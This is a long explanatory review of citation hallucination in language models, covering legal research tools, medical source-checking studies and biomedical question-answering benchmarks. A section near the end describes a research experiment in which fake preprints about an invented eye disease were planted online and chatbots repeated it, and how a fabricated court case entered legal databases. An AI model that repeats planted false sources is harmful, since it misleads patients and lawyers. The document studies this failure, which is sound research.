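Many people don't use the strongest models. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu and colleagues at Princeton gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT's free model from late 2023 to late 2025. They checked the more than 8,000 resulting citations against two case law databases. Early versions of GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3.5, but the improvement then stopped, and GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of its citations, a statistically significant increase. They conclude that the rate is not consistently declining. The study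 did not cover the commercial research tools that law firms pay for.

Part of the setback may come from a change in what the models cite. Liu and colleagues report that newer models put more citations in each document and cite a wider range of less famous cases. Citing only landmark decisions is easier than looking for cases that closely match the facts, so a model that does this can have a lower error rate while being less useful. The court still has to deal with the extra errors, however, and obscure cases take longer to check.

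The finding weakens the argument that language models widen access to legal help. People who cannot afford a lawyer are also less likely to pay for a chatbot, so they may be late to benefit from improvements in the strongest models. Liu and colleagues suggest that providers could automatically switch legal questions to a more advanced model, or have the weaker one decline to answer.

The total number of invented references can also grow while models improve, because it depends on how many people use chatbots and how few of them check the references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 invented references in published and preprint papers in 2025 alone. This figure measures damage to the literature and cannot show whether a given model has become more or less accurate.

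### Why a model guesses

Kalai and colleagues, who tested chatbots on the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, offer a two-part theory of why models invent facts. The first part explains why a model makes errors after learning to predict text, and the second explains why later training does not remove them.

Kalai and colleagues start with a task easier than writing: sorting true statements from false ones in an even mixture of both. A language model can be used for this by counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that a model's error rate when it writes is at least roughly twice its error rate when it sorts, apart from some correction terms that are usually small. If the training text does not equip a model to tell true statements from false ones, the model will also write false ones.

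Sorting fails for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays and page numbers. How often a model gets these wrong depends on how many of them were missing from its training text, which can be estimated with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Having many species that appear only once suggests that the birdwatcher has not yet seen many others.

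Facts in training text work the same way. If 20% of the birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has just finished this first stage of training to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear once are error-prone partly because one mention gives the model little to learn from, but the proof uses them mainly to estimate how many facts are missing from the training text. The same should hold for references, because most scholarly papers attract few citations and many will appear in the training text once or not at all.

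This bound does not make hallucination inevitable. It applies to models whose probabilities match how often things are true and which answer according to those probabilities. A model could avoid the errors by replying "I don't know" whenever it lacked the fact. Models seldom do this, which Kalai and colleagues blame on how developers test them. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compete, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing a title correctly therefore gains a tenth of a point on average if it guesses and nothing if it declines. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

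OpenAI's summary of the paper compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and almost never declined to answer. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined the other 52%. A ranking by correct answers alone would put o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

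Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, *t*, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the average score for giving it is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points, so one wrong answer cancels nine right ones. An answer with a 95% chance of being right then scores 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 on average and is worth giving. At 80%, the average is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and the model does better to decline. Under ordinary scoring, a model that can recall six references out of ten should fill the other four places with guesses. With the penalty it should stop at six, unless it is more than 90% sure of the seventh.

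The proposal works only if a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. Seifi and Seyfi's data show some sign of this. The models supplied no DOI or other identifier for 54% of the invented references, compared with 26% of the rest. But the pattern came from GPT-5.3 and Grok-4, while DeepSeek-V3 attached an identifier to all eight of its invented references. The two GPT-5 models Naser tested, which had the lowest rates by the strict measure, gave only about half as many citations as the other models for the same prompts. This would be expected if they leave out doubtful references, but they may simply write shorter lists.

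Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and a developer has an interest in blaming benchmarks that the whole industry uses. A company can penalise wrong answers in its own training, whatever the public tests reward. But the theory does fit the evidence in an important respect, because it predicts that models will invent things mostly on subjects where they have little training text.

### Topic, search and the wording of the request

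In 2025, Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o about mental health. According to Naser's summary, the model invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28 to 29% on less familiar conditions, such as body dysmorphic disorder. A single average would have hidden this difference. Mugaanyi and colleagues checked 3,451 citations from four models and found hallucination rates above 80% for prompts that referred to lower-income countries.

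In Naser's own test of four fields, 26.6% of citations failed by the strict measure in AI research, much of which is free to read online, and 50.1% failed in structural engineering, where most journals require a subscription. The models also did worse when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" works than for "seminal and foundational" ones. The size of this effect is doubtful, because Naser gives failure rates of 74.1% and 55.0% for the two wordings but only 42% for all citations, and the overall rate cannot be lower than both. The direction is easier to believe, since it was the same for all ten models and a new paper has had less time to appear in training text.

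Search should help most with these recent and obscure works, but it does not guarantee a correct reference. Rao and Callison-Burch gave models with web search the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the full bibliographic record. The models filled in 83.6% of the individual fields correctly but got every field right in only 50.9% of the records. Sometimes the author, title and journal were all wrong, which suggests that the model had substituted a different work. GPT-5 got 59.7% of the fields right for AI papers from 2025 but only 34.6% for those from 2026. Its training data ended before either year, which suggests that the drop comes from search engines indexing new papers late. Since all 931 papers exist, the test mostly measures wrong details in references to real papers, and it shows that these errors can remain common after invented references have become rare.

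The wording of a request also matters. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents under different instructions. Documents written under stricter citation demands had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written without constraints more often contained unsupported claims. Naser likewise found no formal citations in 3,030 answers to questions that did not ask for any. Not asking for references avoids invented ones but leaves the reader with nothing to check. A teacher or editor who insists on a minimum number of sources may make the problem worse if the writer passes the demand on to a chatbot.

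These differences are large enough to reconcile most of the results. Seifi and Seyfi tested a specialised field, recent papers and a fixed number of references without search, which together are nearly everything that makes invention likely. Queen and Zou used broader topics and newer models. Liu and colleagues tested free models on case law, where useful citations must often be obscure. A direct comparison would require running Seifi and Seyfi's prompts on Queen and Zou's newest models, with and without search. Until someone publishes one, it is safer to assume that a near-zero rate applies to strong models on familiar topics rather than to chatbots in general.

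### What a low rate means for thirty references

Even a low rate of invented references adds up over a long list. Suppose a student's essay has 30 generated references, and each has a 5% chance of being invented, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is invented is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If the rate falls to 0.5%, that chance falls to about 14%, but the student still cannot tell whether the list is free of invented references without checking it. The chance falls below 1% only if the model invents no more than about one reference in 3,000. At the 6.57% rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, a legal brief with only ten citations has about an even chance of containing a hallucinated one.

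Treating each reference as independent is a simplification, because invented references tend to cluster in the same lists. In Seifi and Seyfi's test, Grok-4 invented none of its ten references on dangerously raised pressure in the skull, but nine of its ten on monitoring the injured brain. For the same average rate, clustering means that fewer lists contain inventions, but those lists contain more of them. If half the references in one list out of ten were invented, and none in the other nine, the average would still be 5%, but only 10% of the lists would contain an invention. Anyone who finds one invented reference therefore has good reason to suspect the rest of that list.

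Asking a model the same question several times can expose some invented references. Of the citations that a model gave in only one of three attempts at the same prompt, Naser could match 28.6% to a real work. The figure was 88.9% for citations that came up at least twice. A model tends to repeat a real reference it has learned, while the references it invents change between attempts. Repeating the question does not replace looking a reference up, since about one in nine of the repeated citations failed to match.

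## Does a real source make the answer correct?

Retrieval is the main remedy for invented references, and the links it produces nearly always work. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) put 1,200 medical questions to GPT-4 with web search in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, and 99% of its links opened a real page. But GPT-4 gave no supporting source for about three in ten of the statements in its answers. A working link shows only that a document exists, and that document may say something different from the answer, describe other patients or another state's law, or be false.

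### From the question to the link

Retrieval has five steps: forming a search query from the user's question, searching, selecting passages, writing the answer and attaching links. Errors can occur at any of these steps even when every link works.

Legal research tools are good examples because some of them display the documents they retrieved. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) compared those documents with the tools' answers to work out what had gone wrong.

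An AI product may misunderstand the question and rely on real sources about the wrong subject. One question in Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a comparison of legal research products, was what remedies California law gives a buyer "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers in the test recognised that this was about securities, such as shares in an investment fund. Some of the AI products thought it was about real estate, which also has brokers and its own statutes.

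The search usually works by similarity. Software divides the documents into chunks and converts each chunk into a list of numbers. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* calls this the most common setup. The software then retrieves the chunks whose numbers are closest to those of the question. A passage can be close to the question and still be irrelevant. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, the research assistant of the legal publisher LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision by a different judge, probably because the plaintiff's surname was Luther and the text contains the word "judge" nine times.

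The choice of excerpt matters because the model receives only part of the text. When the researchers asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI cited a case about deadlines in the tax court. They could not tell whether the excerpt omitted the detail that would have ruled out the case, or whether the model received that detail and failed to use it.

A model can also misreport the right passage. According to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, the Supreme Court decided in *Robers v. United States*, a loan fraud case, that a lender who receives the property securing the loan has got back part of the money. The Court decided the opposite. Another of the tool's answers credited a court with recognising players' intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*, but the cited passage describes an announcement by the game's maker, the defendant in the case.

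A link to a real source can make a wrong answer look correct. Lexis+ AI presented a rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overruled it. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing anything. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote the statement first and added citations afterwards, leaving out any case that Westlaw's database flags as bad law. Readers would then see the wrong statement without the citation that could most easily have helped them discover the error.

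### Medical answers, statement by statement

Wu and colleagues call their method SourceCheckup. They downloaded 1,200 web pages, a third each from the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, the doctors' reference UpToDate and the Reddit forum AskDocs. They had GPT-4 write one question about each page, then asked GPT-4 with web search and four models without it to answer the questions briefly and give sources.

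GPT-4 then split every answer into statements that a reader could check one at a time, and compared each statement with each linked page. A statement counted as supported if at least one page backed it. This rule is generous, because a statement with the wrong footnote still passes if another page linked in the same answer supports it.

GPT-4 may not be a reliable judge of its own answers, so three doctors also judged 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority verdict 88% of the time, while any two doctors agreed with each other about 85% of the time. This comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because a majority verdict is more consistent than one doctor's opinion. But GPT-4 also agreed with individual doctors 81 to 88% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another. The doctors separately reviewed 110 statements from the search version that the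 method had marked as unsupported, and agreed that 105 were unsupported.

| Model | Links that open | Statements supported | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

Search clearly helped, and some of the remaining failures are less serious than they look. More than 20% of the answers from GPT-4 with search gave no source at all, even though the instructions asked for one, but readers can at least see that the source is missing. Of the answers that did give sources, roughly two-thirds were fully supported. The rest each contained at least one statement that none of the linked pages supported, and a reader would have to open those pages to find out.

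An unsupported statement can still be true. Wu and colleagues measured whether the sources supported the answers, and a model can correctly recall a fact that its sources do not mention. But the reader cannot verify that fact through the links or tell it apart from an error.

When GPT-4 had search, the sources it cited fully supported nearly 80% of its answers to the Mayo Clinic questions but only about 30% of its answers to those from Reddit. One Mayo Clinic page can often answer a question about a disease, whereas people on Reddit ask open-ended questions that require several sources. Patients' own questions are probably more like the ones from Reddit.

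Wu and colleagues collected these answers in January 2024, and all five models are now old. A 2026 study, *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, checked the citations that newer models gave when answering a professional exam. In one of its GPT-5 tests, about 62% of citations to journal articles were correct in every detail, compared with 36% of citations to books. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar pattern. The study's figures measure whether the citations were accurate, which is an easier standard to meet than SourceCheckup's.

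Developers can build a similar check into the product. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, also from 2026, describes a system that breaks a medical answer into single facts and compares each one with the retrieved documents. The system can catch claims that the documents do not support, but not errors in the documents themselves.

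### A real study of the wrong people

To show how they split answers, Wu and colleagues use a sentence about people with two copies of C282Y, a gene variant that can make the body store too much iron. According to the sentence, 28.4% of the men had a documented disease related to iron overload, compared with 1.2% of the women.

Suppose a woman who has learned that she carries two copies of the variant asks a chatbot about her risk. The chatbot finds the study and writes that about 28% of people with two copies have a disease related to iron overload. The link opens a real paper about the right variant, and the paper contains the figure 28.4%, but that figure is for men. Among 1,000 women like those in the study, about 12 would have such a disease, while the chatbot's answer implies 284. Even in a group with equal numbers of men and women, the figure would be 14.8%.

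A careful version of SourceCheckup would mark the chatbot's sentence as unsupported, because the study does not report 28.4% for people in general. If the chatbot had instead written that 28.4% of men with two copies have such a disease, the sentence would be true and the source would support it, so it would pass the check. But it would still mislead a woman who missed the word "men".

According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a 2026 article on health misinformation, a reader needs details such as a study's design, date and population to judge whether it applies to the user's situation. If a summary mentions only "patients" or "carriers", the reader may have to look beyond the summary for those details.

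Lawyers face the same problem with jurisdictions and dates. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the cited authority supports it for the relevant jurisdiction, time and court.

### Legal tools sold as free of hallucinations

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. When they added language models to their databases, they promoted retrieval as the solution to hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, promised that its assistant "does not make up facts".

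Magesh and colleagues tested these claims with 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams, and 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers registered the questions publicly before running the tests, so they could not keep only those that the tools got wrong. They graded the answers by hand, and another grader who had not seen their grades agreed on 85% of a sample of 48.

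The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. For example, the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, but an answer that said so and cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, would count as a hallucination. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

By this definition, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and answered 65% accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33% and answered 42% accurately. Thomson Reuters' other tool, Ask Practical Law AI, searches only a library of guides written by the company's lawyers. It hallucinated on slightly more than one question in six, about the same rate as Lexis+ AI, but gave incomplete answers to 62%. Among complete answers, the share with hallucinations was about 21% for Lexis+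 AI, 44% for Westlaw and nearly half for Ask Practical Law AI. GPT-4 without search hallucinated on more of all the questions than any of the three tools.

The tools failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw, which more often retrieved useful documents but reasoned badly about them. Better retrieval would therefore help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for errors and gave lawyers more to check.

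The vendors objected to the study, and critics complained that it had tested the wrong Westlaw product. The first version, from May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers' requests for access to AI-Assisted Research. According to LawNext (2024), the company granted access shortly after the study came out, and the researchers added the product, which had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

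According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), Thomson Reuters replied that its internal testing showed an accuracy of about 90%, "based on how our customers use it". LexisNexis said that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). In its own statement, LexisNexis added that it had promised "not perfection" but genuine linked citations. LexisNexis thereby concedes most of the argument, because the wrong answer about Judge Wilgarten also had a genuine citation.

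Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions were difficult and may not represent what lawyers usually ask. They wanted to know whether retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination, as the vendors claimed, rather than estimate the error rate in everyday use. That estimate would require records of real questions, which only the vendors have. Trick questions did not inflate the hallucination rate, because the tools were most accurate on the questions with false assumptions and also hallucinated often on the general research questions.

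Both sides' figures could be right. Routine questions may be easier than those in the study, and Thomson Reuters may have counted correct answers without citations as accurate. But outsiders can't check an internal test, and a tool with 90% accuracy would still give a lawyer one inaccurate answer in ten. Magesh and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the study in 2025 and kept the range of 17% to 33%.

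Those figures describe products from spring 2024. Both companies have since released new ones, but the complaints have continued. A public defender in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) recalls asking a tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer sounded reasonable and cited a case, but the case did not say what the tool claimed. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's newer assistant, CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*.

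### Against ordinary chatbots and lawyers

Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, compared three specialised legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT with web search. Law firms contributed 200 research questions. Lawyers answered the same questions and were allowed to use any resource except generative AI. Graders marked all the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

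The specialised tools scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. For the quality of their sources, the specialised tools scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT. When Vals AI combined accuracy, sources and presentation, every AI product scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

These percentages are shares of the available points, so a score of 80% does not mean that one answer in five was wrong. An answer could reach the right conclusion and still lose points for leaving something out. The lawyers lost points this way because they wrote shorter answers, but they received fewer zeros than the AI products. On one question about hospital financial assistance, ChatGPT correctly identified two of the states with a relevant law but cited only an article on the subject, so a lawyer would still have had to find the statutes.

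The choice of participants probably favours AI. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published. Neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis appears in the results. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

A later study, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), did include Westlaw and LexisNexis. It tested the tools they sell for surveying the law of all 50 states, a task that Vals AI had found difficult for every participant. The test had 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, such as whether a state may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and LexisNexis's 64%, while answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50%. Both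 tools did worse than a standard retrieval system from an earlier study.

Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. One wrong answer was that Alaska allows the food stamp deduction, for which the tool cited unrelated sections of Alaska's law. The LexisNexis tool found only 29% of the laws, but 69% of its "yes" answers were right.

Afane and colleagues also tested STARA, a tool that some of them had helped develop, and it was right 83% of the time. Some of its apparent errors turned out to be omissions in the answer key, a survey that federal lawyers had spent months compiling. The survey had missed self-employment programmes in five states, for example. Correcting such omissions raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The researchers made these corrections only for STARA, so the commercial tools' scores may also be somewhat too low. Westlaw's tool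 also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the background they gave the other tools.

Like a survey of laws, a scientific literature review can mislead if it misses most of the relevant sources, even if every citation is correct. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a retrieval system designed to synthesise findings from scientific papers. Suppose such a system finds four trials in which a drug worked and describes each one accurately, but misses six trials in which the drug failed. Every citation would pass SourceCheckup, yet the review's conclusion would be wrong. To notice the error, a reader would have to know about the missing trials or repeat the search.

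### When the source itself is false

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by staring at screens for too long and rubbing the eyes too much. To find out whether language models would treat it as real, her team uploaded two fake studies of the condition to a preprint server, a website for papers not yet peer reviewed. Both studies have since been removed, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*.

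The team left obvious signs that the disease was invented. Osmanovic Thunström told *Nature* that she chose the disease's name because it "sounded ridiculous", and because any doctor would know that "mania" is a psychiatric term that nobody would use for an eye condition. According to passages from *Nature*'s report quoted in the forum post *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real*, an author named Izgubljenovic supposedly worked at Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California, but neither the university nor the city exists.

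ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot repeated the invention anyway, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents. Smithsonian Magazine reports that someone who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids to ChatGPT in 2025, without mentioning the disease, might have been told that bixonimania was a possible cause. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, an article for nurses, adds that chatbots elaborated on the diagnosis and recommended seeing an ophthalmologist. That advice was harmless, and perhaps sensible for someone with persistently sore eyes, but the diagnosis was false.

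Retrieval offers little protection here. Nobody else had written about bixonimania, so a search for the word would at first have found only the fake papers. A model that summarised them faithfully and linked to them would have passed every check of whether its sources supported its answer. A false paper about asthma would be one among thousands of real ones, so the experiment gives little idea of how often chatbots repeat false research on established diseases. It does show that chatbots could overlook signs that a doctor would have noticed in the title.

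Professional databases are better protected than the open web, but false sources have entered them too. When Judge Castel penalised the two New York lawyers in June 2023, he attached to his ruling one of ChatGPT's invented decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, marked with a warning not to cite it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis both imported its full text with the ruling and automatically added links to the citations inside it, which led to other fake cases. Within a few days, both companies replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers. A retrieval tool that searched either database before then could have cited *Varghese* with a working link.

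Lexis and Westlaw now attach warnings to court decisions that discuss hallucinated citations. By June 2026, Lexis had marked 889 decisions and Westlaw 797. The companies try not to link the false citations in these decisions, but UNC Law Library reports that both have occasionally linked a fake case to the real case with the same volume and page number.

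## What test scores in biomedical question answering show

Comparing a medical answer with its sources, statement by statement, is slow, so researchers more often test models on biomedical question answering, using fixed sets of medical or biological questions with known answers. On the best-known set, which comes from licensing exams for US doctors, the strongest model in an October 2026 comparison got 96.9% right. The usual figure for human experts is 87%. Such a high score is good evidence that a model has learned textbook medicine, but much weaker evidence that patients can rely on its answers, because exam questions include the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, and patients' questions often include neither.

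### Four question sets

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) tests models on research papers whose titles are questions. The model is given the title and the abstract without its conclusion, and answers yes, no or maybe. One paper asks whether taking statins before heart bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, afterwards. According to the abstract, 16% of the patients on statins developed it, compared with 33% of the others, so the right answer is "yes". The score is the percentage of right answers, and a model that always answered "yes" would get 55.2%. The answer key records what each paper's authors concluded, which may not be true. The statin study covered about 200 patients at one hospital.

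BioASQ is a yearly contest that began in 2012. The latest round had 280 new questions, according to *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026). Systems search PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, for relevant documents and short passages ("snippets"), and then answer the questions. In a separate phase, they answer using documents and snippets that experts have chosen. *MedCite* (2025) gives the example of a yes-or-no question, "Is medical hydrology the same as Spa?", to which the right answer is yes.

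Other BioASQ questions ask for a single name, such as a gene, or for a list of names. For a single name, a system ranks possible answers and earns one point if the right name is first, half a point if it is second, a third of a point if it is third, and so on. Scores for lists fall when a system leaves out right names or adds wrong ones. Systems also write a paragraph for every question, which experts judge for precision, completeness, repetition and readability.

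MedQA is a set of multiple-choice questions from real and mock licensing exams. Jin, Pan and colleagues collected them from freely accessible websites for *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020). In one question, a 27-year-old man has had pain when urinating for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend but had unprotected sex with someone else on a trip to Cancun. The question gives his temperature, blood pressure, pulse, physical examination findings and several urine test results. It also mentions his diabetes and his mother's arthritis as distractions. The options are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis. A model gets the point for choosing chlamydia and has a one in four chance of doing so by guessing.

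In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, a model reads a conversation that ends with a user's message and writes the next reply. It has no options to choose from, and there is no single right answer. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians on 5,000 such conversations, some of them synthetic, and on 48,562 criteria for grading the replies. TechRound reports that a criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes something harmful. Another language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria a reply meets.

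Suppose one of these conversations began with the parent's midnight question about paracetamol for a feverish two-year-old. The doctors might give 8 points for asking the child's weight, 7 for telling the parent to check the strength of the syrup and 5 for explaining when to call a doctor, and subtract 9 for stating an adult dose. A reply that asks the weight and explains when to call a doctor would earn 13 of the 20 points, a score of 0.65. If it also stated an adult dose, it would earn 4 points, a score of 0.2. The adult dose would endanger the child, but the lower score would change an average over 5,000 conversations too little for anyone to notice.

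### From 37% to 97%

The best system that Jin, Pan and colleagues built in 2020 answered 36.7% of the English MedQA questions correctly. It searched 18 medical textbooks for relevant passages and compared them with the answer options.

ChatGPT did not immediately outperform specialised systems. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT Family of Models for Biomedical Reasoning and Classification*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on more than 10,000 samples from two related tasks, classifying texts and recognising claims about cause and effect. BioBERT, a much smaller model trained on biomedical papers and then adapted to each task, did better on both. In *Is ChatGPT a Biomedical Expert?*, Ateia and Kruschwitz (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could compete with the leading systems on BioASQ when given relevant snippets, even without worked examples, but fell behind the best systems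 without snippets. With snippets, the cheaper GPT-3.5 also kept up with GPT-4 on questions with names or lists as answers, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in finding the right passage.

Google meanwhile adapted its own models to medicine. Its general model Flan-PaLM, the basis for the first Med-PaLM, scored 57.6% on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, according to *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026). Med-PaLM 2 reached 72.3%. Flan-PaLM had set records on several multiple-choice sets, but human reviewers found serious gaps in its written answers, which showed early on that a model could pass an exam without giving good answers.

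Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 14 recent models and set their scores beside earlier ones. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, tested a newer group on MedQA alone. Together they give this history, in percent correct:

| | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
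| Best specially trained systems, 2022 | 50.3 | 52.9 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 86.1 | 73.7 | 81.2 |
| Med-PaLM 2, 2023 | 86.5 | 72.3 | 77.4 |
| Best model, autumn 2026 | 96.9 | 83.8 | 81.6 |
| Human experts | 87.0 | 90.0 | 78.0 |

GPT-6.1 Sol has the top MedQA score, with 1,233 of 1,273 questions right, one more than Gemini 3.8 Flash. A gap this small is meaningless, because the way researchers run the test can change a score far more. On the same questions, Llama 4 Maverick scored 89.9% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study and 83.8% in Freyer and colleagues', probably because Freyer and colleagues told models to return only a letter. They tested Kimi K2.5 twice, and it scored 94.5% when it could reason first and 85.0% when it could not.

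Scores on PubMedQA have barely changed since 2023, probably in part because of its answer key. All twelve models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison missed the same 42 of the 500 questions. One of these is whether a common disability scale is an adequate measure, on its own, of how stroke patients fare. The key's answer is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no". The human score of 78% is labeled "expert", but it comes from one medical student who read the abstracts without their conclusions, and it measures how often the student's answers agreed with the final key. A model that scores higher is better than one student at guessing a paper's conclusion.

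In the preliminary BioASQ results for 2026, the best systems answered every yes-or-no question correctly when given the experts' snippets. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because each of the four rounds had only 11 to 21 such questions and dozens of systems competed for the top score. The best scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.59 on questions asking for a single name and from 0.36 to 0.65 on questions asking for a list. These scores may rise when the experts add synonyms and missing answers to the answer key.

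### Questions the models may have seen

MedQA's questions are publicly available online, so developers may have trained their models on them, and a model could then reproduce an answer it can't work out. Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs of this by giving models only a question's four answer options and prompting them to write the question. The two strongest models recreated about a quarter of the questions closely enough for another language model to rate them a match.

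Memorised questions probably add a few points to MedQA scores but do not account for most of a model's score. On average, the twelve models answered 88.4% of the questions they could recreate and 81.0% of those they could not. This gap may exaggerate the effect of memory, because an easy question is probably easier both to answer and to guess from its options. It could also understate the effect, because a model may have seen a question that it fails to recreate, and nobody outside the companies can check the training data.

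### Options that give hints

Hiding the answer options has a much larger effect. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave the twelve models 2,576 exam questions with and without the options, and had Claude Sonnet 5 compare the free-text answers with the answer key. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two models that Google had trained specially for medicine lost the most, 40.0 and 37.6 points. Smaller models also fell further behind larger ones, which matters to hospitals that run small models on their own computers to protect patients' data. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score measures skill at using the options, by ruling out implausible ones or recognising the right one.

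Their conclusion is sound, but the drop of 31 points overstates the effect because many exam questions make little sense without their options. One MedQA item describes a man with signs of ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control the muscles, and asks which of the following is most likely associated with its cause. The right option is a mutation in a gene called SOD1. A model that cannot see the options might name a different mutation that also causes ALS, and would lose the point even though its answer was medically correct. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar problem with 43 of 1,149 MedQA questions, on which a model lost the point even though its list of answers included one that experts accept as valid.

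In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". In one question, this replaced "Reassurance" as the right response to the patient. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the questions, and the researchers gave six models both versions of those 68, asking them to reason step by step. They argued that a model that reasons through a case should do equally well on both versions, while one that matches familiar patterns should do worse when the familiar answer is missing.

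All six models scored lower. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama 3.3 from 80.9% to 42.6%. The other three lost between 26 and 37 percentage points, though the paper's text and table don't match on which model lost how much. Bedi and colleagues conclude that such systems are more brittle than their scores suggest, and that hospitals should use them only in supporting roles under human oversight.

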